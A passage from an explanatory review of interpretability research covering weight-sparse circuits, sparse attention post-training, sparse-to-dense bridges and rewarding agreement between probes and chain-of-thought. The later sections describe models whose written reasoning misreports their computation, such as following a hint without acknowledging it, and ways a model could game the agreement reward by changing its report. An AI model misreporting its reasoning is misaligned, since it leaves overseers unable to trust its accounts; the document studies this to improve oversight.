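
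The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account by changing activations and watching the output. In this account the query acts only as a constant, so they also replaced it with one throughout the training text, and the model's loss barely changed.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, while others also responded to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues think 41 edges are few enough that someone could find this circuit without already knowing the task.

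### Counting brackets, and a failure on long lists

A Python list has square brackets around it, and a list of lists ends with two closing brackets. To choose between one closing bracket and two, the model must track how deeply the list is nested. Opening brackets activate detector channels. An attention head averages this activation over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents depth. A later head applies a threshold, so the model outputs two closing brackets only if the average is high enough.

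An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. In a made-up example, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably close it with one bracket instead of two.

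Gao and colleagues found the long-list error in the full, unpruned model, where it varied with the activation of the depth channel. The circuit also implied that stray opening brackets would raise the average. When the researchers put some in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error, which suggests that they count in a similar way.

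The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs outside the task, and the complete model made those mistakes. This is the best evidence in the paper that they understood the circuit, because an explanation that only sounded plausible would have given them no particular reason to expect mistakes on long lists.

However, the account leaves a lot out. A simplified drawing of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components the researchers omitted have another 1,217. The researchers also rescaled two activations by hand so they could drop parts that seemed redundant. They think the circuit would have been hard to trace without examples of the task.

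The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, was also only partly clean. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set or string. A later head matches the same name and copies the type forward. The attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the model.

### Whether the circuits match the full model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the full model computes. Interpretability researchers call a circuit "faithful" when it does match, which differs from what the word means when applied to written reasoning. If this evidence is right, someone could fully understand a pruned circuit and still be wrong about how the model works.

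Pruning makes such a mismatch possible because it freezes the unused nodes at their averages. Suppose a node outside the circuit swings between −1 and 1 and disturbs the answer in both directions. Freezing it at its average of 0 removes the disturbance, so the pruned circuit works more cleanly than the full model. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes activations taken from other texts. It also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable without harm. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass. They still defend freezing, arguing that unnatural activations should usually make a circuit look worse, and they point out that removing the circuit ruins performance.

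One way to avoid this dispute is to examine the weights without choosing a task or pruning anything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) did this by setting a single weight to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. Another language model then read those passages and wrote short rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from", the words that begin a Python import.

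They then tested each rule on text that had played no part in writing it. With the weight switched off everywhere, they restored it only where the rule applied, and measured

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − normal loss) ÷ (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

Restoring the weight only where a good rule applies should give a recovery near 1, and restoring it everywhere else should recover almost nothing. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75 per cent of the effect and cover no more than half the text, and restoring the weight where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25 per cent. The strictest version of the test repeated this on ten samples.

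Under that version, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model passed, as did 9.6 per cent of those in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories. Only 1.5 per cent passed in Drori's dense model, which has the same architecture as his sparse one, and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models.

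The order is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Neither the training nor the pruning used anything like this test, so it is a held-out check, and it supports the claim that weight sparsity makes the parts of a model easier to understand. However, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model did not pass. Some of those may have a clear role that a rule about neighbouring tokens can't express. Even for the weights that passed, the rule only describes when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

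### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Another objection is that small circuits may not require special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with about 8 billion parameters. Earlier studies often examined the output of each MLP layer, which mixes the activations of many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of individual neurons before they were mixed, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

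They also used a better method for choosing the neurons. It estimates how much each neuron affects the answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by a gradient. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model in which the nonlinear steps behave linearly for the given sentence. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, froze the others at their average activations and tested the result in the original model.

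The task was to choose the right verb to follow openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. This circuit is as small as those researchers get from sparse autoencoders, which require extra training.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions made particular sense, in six groups that included "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name a different state's capital. Across 50 similar questions, scaling one neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. Suppressing the group for the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer.

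This weakens the case for weight-sparse training, because it shows that researchers can find the neurons behind a behaviour in a model that people already use, without changing its training. But it doesn't overturn the 16-fold difference, because Gao and colleagues had also counted individual neurons before the mixing in their dense model, which was the choice more favourable to that model.

Connections also matter more than neurons for understanding how a model reaches an answer. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections as well, they needed about 100,000 to reproduce just over 80 per cent of the verb preference, while the quotation circuit has 9 edges. The ratio between these figures means little, because the tasks differ, the models are of very different sizes, and the methods define a connection differently. But nobody can read 100,000 connections, and Arora and colleagues say that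 even their sets of neurons are too large for a person to interpret easily. Their circuits also leave the attention heads running as usual, whereas the quotation circuit includes the head that does the copying. For now, researchers can find the important neurons in ordinary models with little computation, and can use weight-sparse models to trace how neurons connect.

### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. If the total number of weights is held constant, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Training for longer improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

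Most of the zeros save no time on current hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a block with a few scattered nonzero weights takes as long as a full one. The general-purpose part of the chip can handle weights individually, but on Nvidia's H100 it performs about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the part that multiplies blocks. Better programs would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close it, because the wiring needed to carry any weight to any place takes up space.

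The most encouraging result for larger models is that widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, since each neuron then has fewer connections. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope instead for a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Researchers might learn from these models' circuits what to look for in stronger systems.

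A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still listed the extra computation and the limit at tens of millions of weights as current problems. In a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the paper's co-authors calls the computation needed for training a "terrible cost". The co-author also considers having to train a new model a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

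Follow-up work has looked for forms of sparsity with fewer drawbacks. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's sparse model keeps a dense output stage, which recovers some of the ability lost under full sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense and limited the activations instead. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and only the 8 most active can affect any given token.

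Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on children's stories to measure what this costs. The loss on new text closely followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. This is a far smaller price than a hundredfold increase in computation, although the formula comes from models with only five layers.

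The sparse model's neurons were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached 66.7 per cent, so the extra neurons do not explain the improvement.

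Circuits for single predictions were also small. Of 15 further examples, 14 needed no more than 50 neurons to reach 95 per cent of the full model's probability, and the median was 12. These circuits, like those in Llama, are sets of neurons. Limiting activations does not limit how many connections each neuron has, so neuron counts cannot be used in place of the edge counts in the OpenAI experiments. These experiments also have not shown that either form of sparsity still works in a model large enough to be useful.

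### Bridges to existing models

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with bridges that translate between their activations. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the opposite.

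Training penalises errors in the translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid, which starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Training updates only the sparse model and the bridges. Each hybrid crosses between the models once, because training on every possible mixture of layers would be impractical.

If the translation works, a change that makes sense in the sparse model should have the expected effect in the dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this on a dense model with four layers. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and computed the change in the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type that would turn "double" into "single". When they used the bridge to apply this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

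Gao and colleagues also changed a channel that is active on lines ending in a colon, such as those beginning with "while". This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker. These two tests on hand-picked nodes are the main evidence for bridges, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

The tests show that the sparse model can be used to find a change that affects the dense model, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps. Training requires only that the activations translate well and the predictions agree, so the dense model could reach the same answer by additional routes that have no counterpart in the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the method to a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, so that the sparse model has less to imitate and takes less compute to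 train.

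## Removing attention connections from a pretrained model

Researchers can train a pretrained model further to remove unnecessary connections, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this for attention in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

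### Attention edges

In each attention head, a token can read from itself and every earlier token. Each such link within a head is called an attention edge. A short paragraph of 64 tokens has 64 × 65 ÷ 2, or 2,080, possible edges per head. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, which makes about 300,000 edges to inspect.

A function called softmax sets how much a head reads along each edge. It turns the products of query and key into positive amounts that add up to 1. For example, products of 3, 1 and 0 become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax can make an amount tiny but never exactly zero, so some information can pass along every edge.

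This makes ordinary attention hard to prune with a penalty. Training could shrink the amounts without removing any edges, and a later layer could magnify what remained. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) addressed the problem in a model that predicts how a scene of several objects will change. An ordinary attention model can predict an object's next state as long as it reads from the right object, and also reading from irrelevant ones doesn't make its predictions worse. Lei and colleagues therefore gave each edge a switch that could close it completely, and penalised the edges that stayed open. Draye and colleagues applied the same switches to language models.

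### Switching edges off

Each edge gets a gate that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). During training, the program sets the gate at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

probability that the edge from token j to token i is open = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A product of 3 opens the gate about 95 per cent of the time, a product of 0 half the time, and a product of −5 less than 1 per cent of the time. The head then computes its softmax amounts as usual and multiplies each by its gate. Training again uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

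The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so its weights can be loaded unchanged. At first, some gates close at random and disturb the model, but Draye and colleagues found that it recovered within a small number of training steps.

The remaining amounts are not rescaled to add up to 1. If all the gates for a token are closed, the head contributes nothing there. An ordinary head cannot do this because its amounts always add up to 1. Some of the edges that training removes may therefore come from heads that had nothing useful to read at that token but had to read something.

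### Holding performance in place

The penalty is the expected number of open edges, which is the sum of all the gate probabilities. With the usual formula, researchers would have to guess how heavily to weight this penalty, and would learn what it cost only afterwards. Draye and colleagues instead fixed the prediction loss they would accept and removed as many edges as that allowed:

minimise Σ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

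E|Aₗ| is the expected number of open edges in layer l, CE is the ordinary loss on the next token, and τ (tau) is the highest acceptable loss. To solve this, the training program works with a single expression:

Σ E|Aₗ| + λ × (CE − τ)

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this expression and adjusts λ to raise it. Here λ multiplies the prediction loss, so a larger λ gives more weight to performance, whereas in the earlier formulas it gave more weight to simplicity. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and training removes more edges, and when the loss is above τ, λ rises and training improves the predictions.

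Suppose closing 100 edges would raise the loss by 0.001. If λ is 50,000, closing them lowers the first term by 100 and raises the second by 50, so training closes the edges. If λ is 200,000, the second term would rise by 200, so training leaves them open. In the largest model tested, the loss jumped about a quarter of the way through training, and the pressure to remove edges eased automatically until the model recovered.

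The number of edges can also vary between heads and between texts. Draye and colleagues contrast this with top-k attention, which keeps a fixed number of edges for each token. A head that copies a word may need one edge, while a head that compares several words needs more, so a fixed number would leave the first with too many edges or the second with too few.

### Adding two-digit numbers

To show what sparse attention can look like, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers, one head per layer, and a vocabulary of ten digits and three symbols. One had ordinary attention and the other had gates and a penalty. Both learned to add correctly.

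In the ordinary model, nearly every token attends to many others, and the attention patterns show no recognisable method. The sparse model's attention pattern resembles the way children learn to add on paper. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits in the matching column. In the second layer, it attends to a carry only if there is one.

In 47 + 38, the position for the last digit of the answer reads the 7 and the 8, and the position for the tens digit reads the 4 and the 3. Since 7 + 8 is 15, the tens position also needs an edge in the second layer to pick up the carried 1. For 42 + 31, that edge should be absent because nothing is carried. Someone who had seen a few of these drawings could probably guess the next one, which is a reasonable informal sign that they understood the pattern.

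The drawings show only where information travels, not how the rest of the model works out that 7 and 8 make 15. Draye and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and used a penalty of fixed strength, so the example shows the penalty's effect on a tiny model but doesn't test whether post-training can reorganise an existing language model in the same way.

### How many edges remained

They used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion, for that test. They retrained all of GPT-2's weights on texts of 64 tokens. They trained OLMo on texts of 512 tokens with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. An extra term in the loss kept each model's predictions close to those of the original. Training took about 14 days, on one H100 processor for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

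After connections were removed, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention edges and OLMo used 0.44 per cent. If these are shares of the edges a token is allowed to use, each GPT-2 head keeps about five edges in total for a 64-token text, and each OLMo head keeps slightly more than one edge per token.

These percentages exaggerate how much the models changed, because every edge in an ordinary model counts as active, even one that carries a ten-thousandth of the total. Many of the removed edges may have done almost nothing, but a researcher would still have had to check each one to find that out.

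Performance stayed close to the original. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501 and OLMo's from 2.24 to 2.287, because Draye and colleagues had set the targets slightly above the starting values. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 2 per cent in GPT-2 and 5 per cent in OLMo. OLMo's scores on a range of standard benchmarks stayed similar. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on larger models, and how much performance would suffer on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

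### Smaller circuits

A model with few edges could still spread each behaviour over all its heads, so Draye and colleagues also compared the circuits behind particular tasks with those in the same model before they removed any edges.

One task is to complete "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", where any ending from 64 to 99 is sensible. The researchers pair this prompt with a corrupted one in which the first year is 1301. They replace each component's activations in turn with those from the corrupted prompt and measure how far the model's preference for the sensible endings falls. They rank the components by the size of this drop, keep the top few, freeze the rest, and look for the smallest set that preserves 90 per cent of the preference.

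Another task is to complete "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John". OLMo also had a version of this task with much longer sentences, and a task where it had to pick the right argument to complete a function's documentation.

Across these tasks, the sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer attention heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer edges. An edge here connects two components, such as an early head and a later one, and is different from the links between tokens that training penalised. The paper's text does not state which task produced the maximum of each range.

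This makes the result more informative than the share of edges left. Training could have met its target while leaving every head with a few edges and a role in every task. The two measures are still related, because a head with no edges on a given sentence can contribute little to the circuit for it. Some of the reduction therefore follows directly from the penalty, as it did with weight sparsity.

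The clearest case was a separate task in which GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence. The ordinary model needed 61 attention heads and the sparse one needed 9. In those 9, each token attended to an earlier token at a fixed distance, which is the pattern of an induction head, a well-known mechanism for copying.

All these counts come from circuits chosen separately for each sentence. When the researchers instead ranked components by their average importance over many versions of a task, the results were mostly similar, but on the task with years the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different years. If so, understanding how it compares years would require learning several small mechanisms instead of one larger one, and counts from single sentences would not show this.

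### Tracing why a head reads from a word

Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which show how concepts in a model influence one another. To draw one, researchers train a separate network called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers using a small number of active features. A feature is a direction in the activations that, ideally, corresponds to one concept. The graph has an arrow wherever one feature affects another.

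When the two features belong to different tokens, attention heads carry the influence between them. In an ordinary model, dozens of heads may contribute to a single arrow, so it takes a lot of work to find out which ones matter and why they read from that token. Draye and colleagues found that the sparse GPT-2 had 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs to consider.

The researchers analyzed the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', which the model should complete with "small". On this prompt, 459 transcoder features were active, and pruning reduced them to 82. Most belonged to four groups, which the researchers labelled opposition, magnitude, brackets and the final answer. Only a few attention heads carried much information from "large" to the end of the prompt. Features for size and for opposition helped explain why those heads read from "large". The same analysis of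 the ordinary model took more computation and gave a much more complicated circuit.

This is useful to researchers because it answers a question that ordinary attribution graphs leave open. But the explanation depends on labels that people gave the features after reading sample passages, and some of those labels are loose. The opposition group also includes comparison, and the passages for one of its features share the word "wider". The bracket features respond to words inside quotation marks. The explanation about opposites is therefore less exact than it may seem.

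### What stays dense

The method leaves almost everything except attention as hard to interpret as before. Each neuron still takes input from every channel of the residual stream, and concepts can still share neurons. A single attention edge carries a list of numbers (64 in GPT-2) that may mix several concepts, and the penalty counts the edge once however much it carries. Training also adjusts the MLP layers, which the penalty doesn't cover, so computation that was spread over many edges could move into those layers.

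Draye and colleagues don't test for such a shift, but another method had a similar problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes SoLU, an activation function designed so that each neuron would represent one concept. More neurons did, but some of the superposition moved elsewhere in the model, passing through a step that rescales activations. The review also reports that sparse attention makes attention patterns interpretable, which is less than making the whole model interpretable. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with weight sparsity or with limits on superposition.

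Even a clean attention pattern can be misleading. In 2021, Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested the assumption that sparse attention points to the words that influenced an answer in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* By the time a later layer reads from a position, the activations there already contain information from other words. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between each word and the activations at its position, whether or not attention was sparse. An edge to the position of "large" in the eighth layer therefore doesn't show that the head is reading the word "large". This objection applies less to the circuit experiments, which change activations and measure the effect, and to the attribution graph, which shows which features are present at the position.

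No one has tested whether people understand the sparse models better. Draye and colleagues report no experiment in which people used the circuits, or in which a circuit predicted how the model would behave on a new kind of input. Gao and colleagues did run the second kind of experiment, using their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes on long lists. In a comparable test here, someone might try to predict, from the features that guide a head, which unfamiliar sentences would make it read from a particular word. The evidence so far supports only the claim that the graph is smaller and takes less work to trace, and Draye and colleagues caution that sparse circuits are not complete explanations.

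Understanding a sparse circuit also teaches a person less about the original model than the similar losses suggest. The heads in the sparse and ordinary circuits overlapped by only 40 to 50 per cent, so post-training changed which heads the model uses. A developer who wanted to rely on these circuits would probably have to deploy the sparse model.

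## Rewarding agreement between a probe and the written reasoning

Sparse weights and sparse attention can make a model's computation easier to trace, but neither trains the model to describe that computation accurately. Hong and colleagues used probes to detect how a model was solving a problem, then rewarded the model when its chain of thought showed the same method. They tested this on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

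### Two labels and one score

A model can answer the question "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" in two ways. It can work out that the spouse is Justin Bieber and then recall that his mother is Pattie Mallette, or it can recall Pattie Mallette directly if it has stored that answer. Justin Bieber is called the bridge entity, and Hong and colleagues test whether the model uses him as an intermediate step in its reasoning.

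Each response gets two yes-or-no labels. The internal label is "yes" if a probe detects the strategy in the model's activations. The written label is "yes" if the chain of thought shows the strategy. The response counts as faithful if the labels match, whether both are "yes" or both are "no", and whether or not the final answer is right. Before training, Llama 3.1's responses to such two-step questions divided like this:

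| | Strategy in the written reasoning | Strategy not in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the strategy | 12.2% | 17.5% |
| Probe does not detect it | 32.0% | 38.4% |

In 32.0 per cent of responses, the model wrote a step that the probe could not find (an unsupported claim). In 17.5 per cent, it left out a step that the probe did find (an omission).

The labels match in about half of all responses, but the score, which the researchers call CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA), is not this simple percentage. It averages two F1 values, one for each label:

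F1 = 2 × matches on that label ÷ (2 × matches on that label + all mismatches)

For "yes", this is 24.4 ÷ (24.4 + 49.5), or 0.33. For "no", it is 76.8 ÷ (76.8 + 49.5), or 0.61. The average is about 0.47.

The score averages the F1 values for "yes" and "no" so that a common label doesn't hide failures on a rare one. When Qwen3 answered questions that contained hints, its labels matched 81 per cent of the time, mostly because the hint had no effect and the model didn't mention it. The F1 value was 0.89 for "no" but only 0.28 for "yes", so the score was 0.59.

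The score of 0.47 is slightly below the score of about 0.49 that would be expected if Llama's two labels were unrelated but each was "yes" as often as before. Knowing whether Llama wrote down the right bridge therefore didn't help a reader predict whether the probe would find it.

### Three tasks with a known strategy

The two-step questions come from the TwoHopFact dataset. The prompt tells the model to answer in exactly two steps and to name the bridge entity in the first. To detect the bridge internally, Hong and colleagues trained a probe on one-step questions, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The probe learned to predict the first token of the answer from the activations at the end of the name "Hailey Bieber". For the two-step question, they applied the probe at the end of the same name in both the question and the model's first written step. The internal label is "yes" if the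 probe predicts the first token of "Justin Bieber" in either place.

The written label depends on an exact text match with the correct bridge. If the model names someone else and the probe also detects that person, the researchers set both labels to "no". The response then counts as faithful but wrong.

The second task is a version of the hint test. Each multiple-choice question ends with a hint, a line in which the user favours a wrong option. To train the probe, the researchers ran each question with and without the hint, and counted the model as influenced if the hint raised the probability of the suggested option by more than 0.1. The probe had to detect this influence using only the run with the hint. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

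According to the paper's main text, this probe reads the last token of the hint, but according to the appendix, it reads the letter of the final answer. At the end of the hint, the model hasn't written anything yet, so all its responses to a question would get the same internal label, and the reward could only distinguish between different reports. By the answer letter, the model has written its reasoning, which can affect the activations the probe reads.

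The third task is to multiply two-digit numbers by long multiplication. For 62 × 79, the model should write 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, then add them to get 4,898. But it might ignore these partial products and recall the answer. The researchers tested this by changing one partial product by up to 9 and letting the model continue. If they change 558 to 563, a model that adds the partial products will write 4,903, while one that recalls the answer will still write 4,898. They changed each partial product in turn and counted the model as adding if its sum shifted by exactly the same amount in at least one case. The probe learned to predict this result from the model's activations just before the sum.

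The written label for multiplication is "yes" if the partial products add up to the answer that the model wrote. This checks arithmetic more than honesty. The prompt requires every response to show long multiplication, and a model that really adds the partial products but makes a slip is labeled "yes" for what it did and "no" for what it wrote. In one example, Qwen3 wrote 558 and 4,340 correctly and then gave their sum as 4,858. The response counts as unfaithful, although a reader could see what the model had tried to do.

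The probes' accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. Hong and colleagues also checked that the multiplication probe wasn't just detecting whether the model knew the answer. They compared responses that added the partial products but got a wrong answer with responses that recalled the right one. On average, the probe scored the first group higher, at 0.59 against 0.34 for Qwen3 and 0.60 against 0.50 for Gemma 2. The probe therefore tracks something other than correctness, though less clearly in Gemma 2.

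### Scores before training

Across the three tasks and three models, the scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759. The most accurate model was not always the most faithful. Gemma 2 was the most accurate on two-step questions but had the lowest score, and Qwen3 was the most accurate at multiplication but scored well below Gemma 2.

The most common mismatch depended on the task. On two-step questions, it was the unsupported claim for all three models, in 32 to 54 per cent of responses. The same was true of Qwen3 and Gemma in multiplication, where they wrote out partial products that added up but recalled the answer from memory. Llama's most common mismatch there was the slip in addition, at 26 per cent. On questions with hints, Llama and Gemma mostly made omissions, following a hint without acknowledging it in their reasoning in 27 and 30 per cent of responses respectively. Hints rarely influenced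 Qwen3, and its mismatches were split about equally between omissions and unsupported claims.

The unsupported claims on two-step questions are the hardest to interpret. Hong and colleagues take them as a sign that the model reached its answer by a shortcut, which earlier researchers had also observed. But a model that writes "Justin Bieber" must have computed that name somewhere. The probe reads one layer at the end of "Hailey Bieber", and the model may compute her spouse a few tokens later or in another layer. Once it has written the name, it can also use it in the next step. Some of these claims may therefore accurately describe steps that the probe missed.

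The opposite error is also possible, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap between detection and use can be for a related method. They had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at each answer. They then removed the features on both lists and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

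Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other features. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54 per cent also had an above-median effect, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Finding the same concept in the written reasoning and in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the concept produced the answer. Of the three probes that Hong and colleagues used, the one for two-step questions is the most vulnerable to this problem, because they trained it to find a name. They trained the other two to predict the result of an intervention, either adding a hint or changing a partial product.

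### The reward

Hong and colleagues trained the models with the usual form of reward for matching reasoning, accuracy + λ × agreement, where λ is 1 and agreement is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. If a correct answer also earns 1 point, a correct answer with matching labels earns 2 and a wrong answer with mismatched labels earns 0. A wrong answer with matching labels earns 1, the same as a correct answer with mismatched labels. Yu and colleagues' method avoids this tie by giving its bonus only to correct answers.

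One of the paper's examples of improvement may be a tie of this kind. The question is about how preschool children do forward rolls, and the hint favours D, a wrong option. Before training, Llama answered C and didn't mention the hint, although the probe detected its influence. After training, Llama wrote that C described the most typical problem, acknowledged the suggestion of D, and chose D. The labels now match, but the model has adopted the hinted answer. If C is correct, both responses earn 1 point.

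The accuracy term is meant to stop the model from getting matches in trivial ways. In multiplication, for example, a model could always recall the answer and write partial products that don't add up to it. Both labels would then be "no" every time, and the model would get the full agreement reward. The accuracy term doesn't prevent every such shortcut, because a model can change its report without changing its answer.

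Qwen3 could have raised its average reward on the questions with hints by never mentioning a hint. Before training, the labels from the probe and the written reasoning matched on 80.9 per cent of these questions. The probe detected an influence in only 13.8 per cent, so never mentioning a hint would have raised the match rate to 86.2 per cent, but lowered the CIA score from 0.59 to 0.46. The score protects rare labels by averaging two F1 values. The reward lacks this protection because it counts matches one response at a time.

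### Three training methods and their results

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each training question and used them in three ways. Rejection sampling trains the model on the responses with matching labels, including those with wrong answers, so it ignores the accuracy term. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs the three responses with the highest rewards with the three lowest and makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. It drops pairs with equal rewards, so it never directly compares a wrong, faithful response with a correct, unfaithful one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes each response more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average of its group.

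This table gives the results for whichever method raised the CIA score most. The score from a second tool, which the researchers kept out of training, is explained below.

| Task | Model | Method | CIA by probe | CIA by second tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.1 | Rejection sampling | 0.467 → 0.587 | 0.513 → 0.587 | 0.200 → 0.269 |
| | Qwen3 | Rejection sampling | 0.511 → 0.712 | 0.390 → 0.484 | 0.274 → 0.268 |
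| | Gemma 2 | Rejection sampling | 0.448 → 0.689 | 0.450 → 0.516 | 0.329 → 0.332 |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 | DPO | 0.595 → 0.689 | 0.607 → 0.674 | 0.697 → 0.690 |
| | Qwen3 | DPO | 0.586 → 0.707 | 0.571 → 0.652 | 0.808 → 0.803 |
| | Gemma 2 | DPO | 0.574 → 0.729 | 0.581 → 0.694 | 0.749 → 0.734 |
| Multiplication | Llama 3.1 | Rejection sampling | 0.587 → 0.692 | 0.618 → 0.728 | 0.347 → 0.460 |
| | Qwen3 | DPO | 0.590 → 0.678 | 0.611 → 0.639 | 0.763 → 0.847 |
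| | Gemma 2 | DPO | 0.759 → 0.870 | 0.707 → 0.725 | 0.629 → 0.788 |

The score improved by a statistically significant amount in 25 of the 27 combinations of model, task and method. GRPO generally gave the smallest gains, and on multiplication it lowered Llama's score from 0.587 to 0.521.

The training had little effect on accuracy in the first two tasks, where no method lowered it by more than 0.015. In multiplication, every method raised accuracy, by as much as 0.185 for Gemma with rejection sampling. But the accuracy figures for the hint task come from the same questions without hints, so they would not show whether training had made a model more willing to follow a wrong suggestion, as in the example about forward rolls.

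Hong and colleagues also trained with each half of the reward alone, using DPO. Rewarding only accuracy left the score near or below its starting value on every task, so the gains did not come from practice at the tasks. Rewarding only agreement raised the score almost as much as the full reward did on two-step questions and hints, but made the answers less accurate. In multiplication, it improved both the score and accuracy. This makes sense if the models were more accurate when they added the partial products than when they recalled the answer.

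### Changing the reasoning or changing the report

Training can make the labels match by changing either the reasoning or the report. Changing the report describes the existing computation better, whereas changing the reasoning replaces the computation that people wanted to understand. To tell which had happened, Hong and colleagues followed individual questions through training and recorded which label changed. They published this breakdown for Qwen3 trained with DPO.

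In multiplication, the internal label changed. In the largest shift, 7.6 per cent of problems moved from unsupported claims to responses in which both labels were "yes". Qwen3 began to use the partial products that it had previously only written out.

The researchers then changed the partial products again, in the original and trained models, and measured how often this changed the output, which they call the causal effect rate. On problems where training had moved the labels towards agreement, the rate rose from 29 to 72 per cent, averaged over the three models. This is good evidence that training did more than teach the models to produce activations that satisfy the probe, because the test doesn't rely on reading activations.

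The size of the increase is less informative, because the researchers selected these problems for having labels that changed in the right direction and had trained the probe to predict almost exactly this test. Some increase would appear even if the models hadn't changed, since an error in the original label can look like an improvement when the later label is correct. Across all the test problems, the change followed the same pattern but was smaller.

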